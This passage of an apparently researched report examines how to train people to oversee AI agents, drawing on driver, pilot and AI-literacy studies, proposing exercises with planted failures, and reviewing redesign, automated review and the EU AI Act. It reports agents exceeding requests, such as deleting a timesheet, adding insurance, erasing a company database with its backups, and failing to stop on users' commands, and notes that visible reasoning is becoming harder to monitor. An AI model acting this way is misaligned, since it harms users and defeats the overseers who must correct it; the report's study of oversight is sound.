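| Training | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 11.9 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Video and drivers' mistakes | 10.8 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Video and feedback | 29.2 | 12.4 | 15.8 |

The feedback group improved the most, but the final test repeated the questions from the first one. People in that group had already seen the answers, so they may have improved partly by remembering them.

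The drivers then used each system in a simulator, where they were supposed to turn it off when it reached a limit. All three groups made the right decision about 70% of the time, with no significant difference. In heavy traffic, 98% of drivers responded correctly, but only 43% turned off cruise control in a dark tunnel.

Some of the wrong decisions may have been sensible, because the researchers had programmed the systems to keep working properly beyond their supposed limits. A driver who left cruise control on in the tunnel saw it working and had little reason to turn it off.

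The other experiment varied whether people trained by video or in a real car, and whether they watched a demonstration or took part. The 60 participants learned more in the car than from video, but again neither factor significantly affected their decisions. They made the right decision in 372 of 540 simulator trials (69%) and crashed in 28. Twelve of the crashes happened on a sharp curve, mostly because drivers apparently did not see the curve coming or expected cruise control to slow the car.

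Zhang, Kim and Brennan suggest that training in the car may help most in situations like those practised, such as the sharp curve. Their results offer little support for this, since 18 of the 30 people trained in the car made the right decision on the curve, compared with 19 of the 30 trained by video.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so all the types of training may have improved decisions by the same amount, as the manual and the course apparently did in the study by Merriman and colleagues. The experiments do show that one training method can lead to higher scores on a knowledge test than another without leading to better decisions.

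### Teaching drivers their own role

All this training focused on what the car could not do. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, compared that approach with videos about the driver's responsibility while the system is on. A list of limitations can be too long to remember. In DeGuzman's survey, experienced users who knew more about the limitations also did not differ significantly from those who knew less in how much they trusted the systems or intended to rely on them.

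DeGuzman and colleagues' *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports a simulator study in which drivers used automation while a second task competed for their attention and a monitor reminded them to watch the road. When there was no sign of trouble ahead, drivers taught about responsibility looked away for three seconds or longer less often than untrained drivers or those taught about the automation's limitations. Both the drivers taught about responsibility and the untrained drivers took control sooner than those taught about limitations, so learning a list of limitations may have slowed people down.

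One possible reason is that people who have learned a list try to work out whether the situation is on it, while people who have learned to keep watching can respond to anything unusual. The training about responsibility still did not prepare people equally well for everything. It helped more with the types of event it had covered, where, for example, people spent more time looking at early signs of trouble.

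### How airlines grade a changed aircraft

Aviation has a more systematic way of deciding when an explanation is enough. When a manufacturer introduces a variant of an existing aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assigns one of five grades to the differences from the aircraft pilots already fly. The grade sets the minimum kind of differences training pilots need, which covers only what has changed.

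| Grade | Minimum training |
|---|---|
| A | Pilots read about the change, for example in a bulletin |
| B | Pilots receive guided instruction, such as a lecture or computer course |
| C | Pilots practise on a device that reproduces the relevant system |
| D | Pilots practise manoeuvres on a flight training device |
| E | Pilots train in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

For grades A and B, the FAA assumes that pilots need only new knowledge. From grade C upwards, they must also practise using it. The FAA sets separate grades for checking pilots' skills and for how recently they must have flown the variant, because a pilot may learn a difference and later forget it.

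These grades are based on expert judgment and test flights, not on trials comparing training methods. They also depend on the regulator understanding the change. At first, pilots moving to the 737 MAX needed only grade B training, but the FAA required simulator sessions after the two crashes.

Airline pilots return to a simulator regularly, often every six to twelve months, to practise emergencies they may never meet in flight. This keeps rarely used responses fresh, but those responses can come to depend on familiar circumstances. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies from their regular training. They responded well when each emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

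Less predictable practice may help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise aircraft control problems in a varied, unpredictable order, while ten others practised the same problems predictably. The first group took longer to identify the problems during practice but did better in a later surprise test, so performance during practice was a misleading measure of how well the training worked.

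Pilots may also need to understand automation more deeply than training designers expect. Researchers quoted in Carrier Management's *Should drivers using vehicles with autonomous features be trained on those features* (2019) said that predicting what automation would do next took more knowledge of how it works than they had thought. This is consistent with DeGuzman's result, because pilots have weeks of training and a driver may watch one short video.

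### Teaching people to doubt an AI

Teaching people how an AI works has had disappointing effects on how they use it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment in which high school students solved mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some of the students, chosen at random, first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Reading the text did not reduce over-reliance on the wrong suggestions compared with the control group.

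Across the study, students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this rate, but it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions. In the letter-writing experiment by Rismani and colleagues, a longer explanation of the AI improved people's understanding, but they left more errors in their letters.

Both trials measured behaviour, which many of the driving studies did not. But they tested people in a single session with an AI that only made suggestions, not an agent, so they don't directly show whether training would lead people to check an agent's files or stop a run in time.

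The owner's manual in the simulator study by Merriman and colleagues worked better, perhaps because it gave drivers something specific to look for. A driver who has learned not to use the automation in glaring sunlight can see the glare, but a student who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes still has to work through the puzzle to find out whether an answer is wrong.

Supervising an agent involves both kinds of knowledge. A user who learns that a certain setting lets the agent send email without asking can look at that setting. But no similar sign shows when an agent has misread a date, so a user who knows this sometimes happens can only catch the error by checking the date.

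### Which training suits which cause

If a user wrongly believes that an agent will show a draft before sending it, a clear explanation should be enough to correct the belief. The driving trials support this, since manuals, guides and videos all improved knowledge. A trainer can also ask the user to predict what the agent will do and then show what happens. This would reveal false beliefs that the user is too confident in to ask about, like some car owners' belief that cruise control could steer.

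An automatic response needs different training, because the person may already know the right answer. A user who types "wait" out of habit would have to practise typing "stop" while busy with something else and without warning of a test. The study by Landman and colleagues is the closest evidence that such practice helps, though its pilots were learning to handle an unfamiliar aircraft model rather than unlearning a habit.

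A checklist can also help by reminding the person at the right moment. The RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) describes a University of Nottingham simulator study of experienced drivers in a car that could drive itself under some conditions. Those whose training included a checklist behaved in a more measured way and better understood the car's limits. The training had other parts, so the checklist may not account for all of the improvement.

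If the cause is misplaced trust, users need to know how often the agent fails and on which tasks. Making them more suspicious is not enough. Both the manual and the online course lowered drivers' trust in automation, and the ChatGPT text led students to reject good advice. A better lesson would include tasks the agent does well alongside those it gets wrong, and test whether users can tell them apart.

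These trials mostly measured what people learned, not whether they lost old habits. Several deliberately recruited people who had never used the system, so those participants had no habits from an earlier version to overcome. All the participants knew how to drive an ordinary car, but no trial tested whether training removed a particular response they had learned from ordinary driving.

The trials also give little evidence of how long the benefits last. Merriman and colleagues tested knowledge immediately after the online course, and the longest follow-up after a driving lesson was about a week. Those intervals may be long enough to show that people remember a fact, but a person could still fall back on an old response months later, particularly if they kept using the older system every day.

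## What overseers of agents need to relearn, and what training cannot fix

No published trial appears to have tested a course that teaches chatbot users to supervise agents. Research on drivers, pilots and agent users is enough to design one, though some parts would be much better supported by evidence than others.

### A replacement for each habit

The programme below pairs each chatbot habit with a skill to replace it. Trainees would practise in a separate account with invented files and messages, so mistakes do no harm.

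| Habit | Replacement skill | Practice | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the reply | Open what the agent changed or sent, starting with anything the user cannot undo | Compare the agent's closing message with a folder that doesn't match it | Share of mismatches found |
| 2. Nothing happens between messages | Check the agent's log and schedule after time away | Leave the agent for ten minutes, then list what it did | Share of unattended actions listed |
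| 3. Each conversation starts afresh | Find and correct saved notes | Trace a repeated mistake to a false note | Whether the mistake returns in a new session |
| 4. Instructions stay in force | Turn an important limit into a standing rule | Write the rule, then ask the agent to break it | Whether the software blocks the action |
| 5. Typing or closing the window stops it | Use the product's stop command and confirm that everything has ended | Stop a run without warning, while busy with something else | Seconds until the last program ends |
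| 6. Same box, same system | Check the permission mode before giving a task | Predict what the agent will do in each mode, then watch it | Share of correct predictions |

The first habit has the most evidence behind it, much of it discouraging. The people studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could see an agent's full record and still accepted nearly half of its wrong answers. Trainees therefore need quick checks that reveal when the work has gone wrong, in addition to being told to look at the record.

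Passi and Singh describe such a check from the fruit fly laboratory. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and anyone who knows this can spot a serious mistake in seconds. It takes an expert to invent a good quick check, and the researcher described an error that even this one can miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right.

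Trainees may also need practice in asking whether they could undo an action. When Yan's participants approved each action individually, 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, which they had not asked it to do. The same number let it add $12 of travel insurance. This is only weak evidence that people give little weight to permanence, since an old timesheet may not seem worth keeping.

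The best evidence for the sixth habit comes from research on drivers. Half of the Gothenburg drivers confused two functions that researchers had just explained to them, so a trainer should ask trainees for predictions instead of relying on an explanation.

Evidence for the fourth and fifth skills comes mainly from product documentation and from accidents such as the one in Summer Yue's inbox. This evidence shows that the old response can fail, but not that practice would replace it. People also have trouble writing rules that match their own views. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should ever take certain actions. Some answered "never" but then wrote a rule telling the assistant to ask. When it asked about 56 such actions that went beyond the request, they approved 24. A course should therefore teach people to write a rule forbidding an action when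 they already know their answer is "never".

Evidence for the third skill comes from MemoSync, whose users judged an agent's notes more accurately than people without it did. But MemoSync displayed the notes for them, so the result is better evidence that a tool helps than that training does. There are no user studies to support the second skill.

### One exercise in full

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. A trainer could use canaries to find out whether an update has made someone's old responses unsafe. The exercise below follows the form of Yan's simulated day, in which everyone saw the same scripted actions and Yan knew beforehand which ones went beyond the request.

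The trainee runs a small company's office with an agent for two 25-minute rounds, each with a short break away from the screen. In each round the agent takes 24 actions, 16 sound and eight planted failures. Between the rounds, the trainer installs an update and hands over half a page describing the changes. The agent now sends email without asking, keeps notes between conversations, works during the trainee's breaks and stops only on an exact command. It still asks before spending money or permanently deleting anything.

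| Planted failure | Right response before the update | Right response after it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports filing three invoices, but the folder holds two | Open the folder | The same |
| The agent estimates total sales from one branch and happens to come close | Open the calculation | The same |
| The agent asks to delete the only copy of a contract | Refuse | The same |
| The agent asks to buy software that nobody requested | Refuse | The same |
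| The agent addresses a price list to the wrong client | Refuse when it asks to send | Require a draft before the task starts |
| The agent keeps using a wrong deadline | Open a new chat | Correct the saved note |
| The agent starts renaming files in the wrong folder | Type "wait" | Type the exact stop command and check that the renaming has ended |
| An invitation that clashes with another meeting arrives during the break | Refuse when the agent asks to accept it | Read the log and cancel the acceptance |

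The score is the percentage of failures caught minus the percentage of sound actions stopped. The subtraction prevents a trainee from getting full marks by stopping every action, which would score 100 − 100 = 0.

Suppose a trainee catches seven of the eight failures in the first round and wrongly stops two of the 16 sound actions. The score is 87.5 − 12.5 = 75. In the second round the trainee catches four failures and again stops two sound actions, so the score falls to 50 − 12.5 = 37.5.

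The trainer then looks at which failures the trainee missed. If the trainee caught all four that still call for the same response and none of the four that now call for a different one, the update is the likely cause. If the trainee caught two of each, fatigue or a harder second round is more likely. The trainer can check by keeping half of the class on the old version for the second round and seeing whether that half's scores also fall.

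A few questions at the end would show whether a trainee who typed "wait" after the update believed it still worked or typed it out of habit.

Eight failures are too few to grade an individual. Someone who catches three-quarters of such failures in the long run will miss at least two out of four about 26% of the time. The scores are more useful for finding which changes confuse a whole class.

A third of the agent's actions are also wrong or need correcting, far more than in most real work, so trainees will be more watchful. An employer could check whether the skills last by planting an occasional canary in ordinary work, as long as somebody can withdraw it before it does damage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, because an employer could reuse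 the results in performance reviews.

### Lessons that go out of date

A course written in July 2026 would have taught Claude Code users to expect a prompt before each file change, but by mid-August that was wrong for many new sessions. A February course on OpenClaw could have taught people to type "wait", which is no longer a documented stop phrase. Advice to follow an agent's reasoning may also become outdated, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

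Stop phrases and mode names can change with each release, so they belong on a dated card that is updated each time. Other lessons should last longer, such as testing the stop command on a harmless task before starting a real one. Developers could also grade updates by how much training they require, as the FAA does for aircraft variants. A notice would be enough for a renamed menu, but users would need practice if an agent that used to wait for approval began to act without it.

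### Retraining the overseer

The best argument for training is that good supervision depends partly on things only the user knows. The students who tried OpenClaw mostly thought its email to the professor was adequate or good, but they had wanted to preview it before it was sent. An automated check of the message might have found nothing wrong. Training can also start immediately, with the products people already have.

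One objection to training is that it puts the burden on the person with the least power over the system. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions helped to cause. An employer who has trained staff may find it easier to blame them when an agent deletes a database. Yet no training would have helped at PocketOS, where the agent erased the database and its backups in about nine seconds.

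Trials with drivers also showed that better knowledge often doesn't lead to better decisions. Training is most promising where users have time to act, can see that something is wrong and have working controls. Developers largely determine whether those conditions exist.

### Redesigning the system

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough for oversight, because that person can intervene in time only with adequate knowledge of the agent, a sufficient view of what it does and meaningful control over it. In the products they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglected the knowledge and observation that users need to tell when to intervene.

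They therefore want developers to let users click on any part of a result and see the steps behind it. Organisations that use agents should decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or make it redo the work, and should give those people time for the job.

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when the machine fails. An agent's user must also get a job done while supervising, and receives far more material than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the next system could learn to write smoother summaries.

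If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people with no chatbot experience would also become worse overseers over time, and a single course could not prevent it. They therefore recommend regular practice of the underlying work without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.

The evidence for this decline is still thin. It includes users' own accounts, research on earlier kinds of automation and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. None followed agent overseers long enough to show them losing the ability to supervise. Anthropic's records even show experienced users interrupting Claude more often than newcomers, although frequent interruptions do not prove good judgment. The argument about training on approvals describes a possibility, and Mitchell and colleagues present no case of it happening. Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is not independent support.

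Some people object that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to take longer, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

A more practical argument for redesign is that it can make old habits work again. OpenClaw's developers added Yue's failed commands to the phrases that stop a run, which was much quicker than teaching every user the original phrases. Similarly, listing overnight actions at the top of the chat window would help people who never think to open a log.

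Redesign does not always improve supervision. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten users of programming agents about how they review an agent's plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter".

Felder and colleagues then built a display that shows a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts. Sixteen developers used both this display and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. With the new display, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also reported feeling more in control, but the reviews took longer.

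Users' reports of feeling in control are weak evidence of better oversight. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission designs, including the one that allowed the most unrequested actions. The extra time also matters, because people may avoid a tool that slows them down. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

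### Handing routine review to software

Anthropic's answer is to have software decide most individual requests instead of the user. Software does not get tired, and in the company's study of hired testers, its automated check blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. No training trial with drivers or AI users has improved behaviour by close to that much.

But the check has to determine what the user has authorised, which was the earlier version's weak point. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Bainbridge's irony is hard to avoid, because people who no longer review routine requests will get less practice before they face the few that matter most. Planted failures would be especially useful for them.

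Yan's experiment with 113 people also tested automated review. For one group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The table compares this group with the people who approved every action and those who first set their own standing rules.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
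| AI model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points lower than that of automated review. Only the first gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result was similar when the analysis excluded people whom Yan had assigned to the rules group without randomisation.

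The rules did little because most of them were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. All the actions that involved reading private information went beyond the request, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the request needed. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never". But they could not have known in advance that all these actions would go beyond the request, and it was reasonable to keep the decision open.

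Yan proposes narrower rules, such as one that lets the agent message familiar recipients freely but requires it to ask before messaging new ones. For actions the user can undo, the software could also run a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

The experiment doesn't show how well an automated check would do by itself. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people then approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked every referred action instead, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the day's tasks required. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed action does compared with an unwanted one.

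People in the automated group also saw fewer routine prompts, yet they blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who saw all 18. Removing prompts saves time, but it did not noticeably improve people's judgment in a session this short. We would need a longer trial to learn whether removing them prevents habituation.

### What EU law requires

European Union law addresses both training and design. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that provide AI systems, or use them professionally, to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

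An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 weakened this duty. Under the new wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. A company could probably satisfy the article with a general course that includes no practice in stopping a running agent.

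Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against their own overreliance, and override or reverse the system's actions. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks hardly consider whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

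The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I. The amendment rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide, but this is only partly true of Article 4, under which companies still have a duty, though a weaker one.

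These provisions do little for a student with an email agent. The Act places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Article 4 covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, but not its customers. An agent that answers a student's email would not normally count as high-risk either. Someone who moves from a chatbot to an agent at home therefore depends on whatever the developer chooses to explain.
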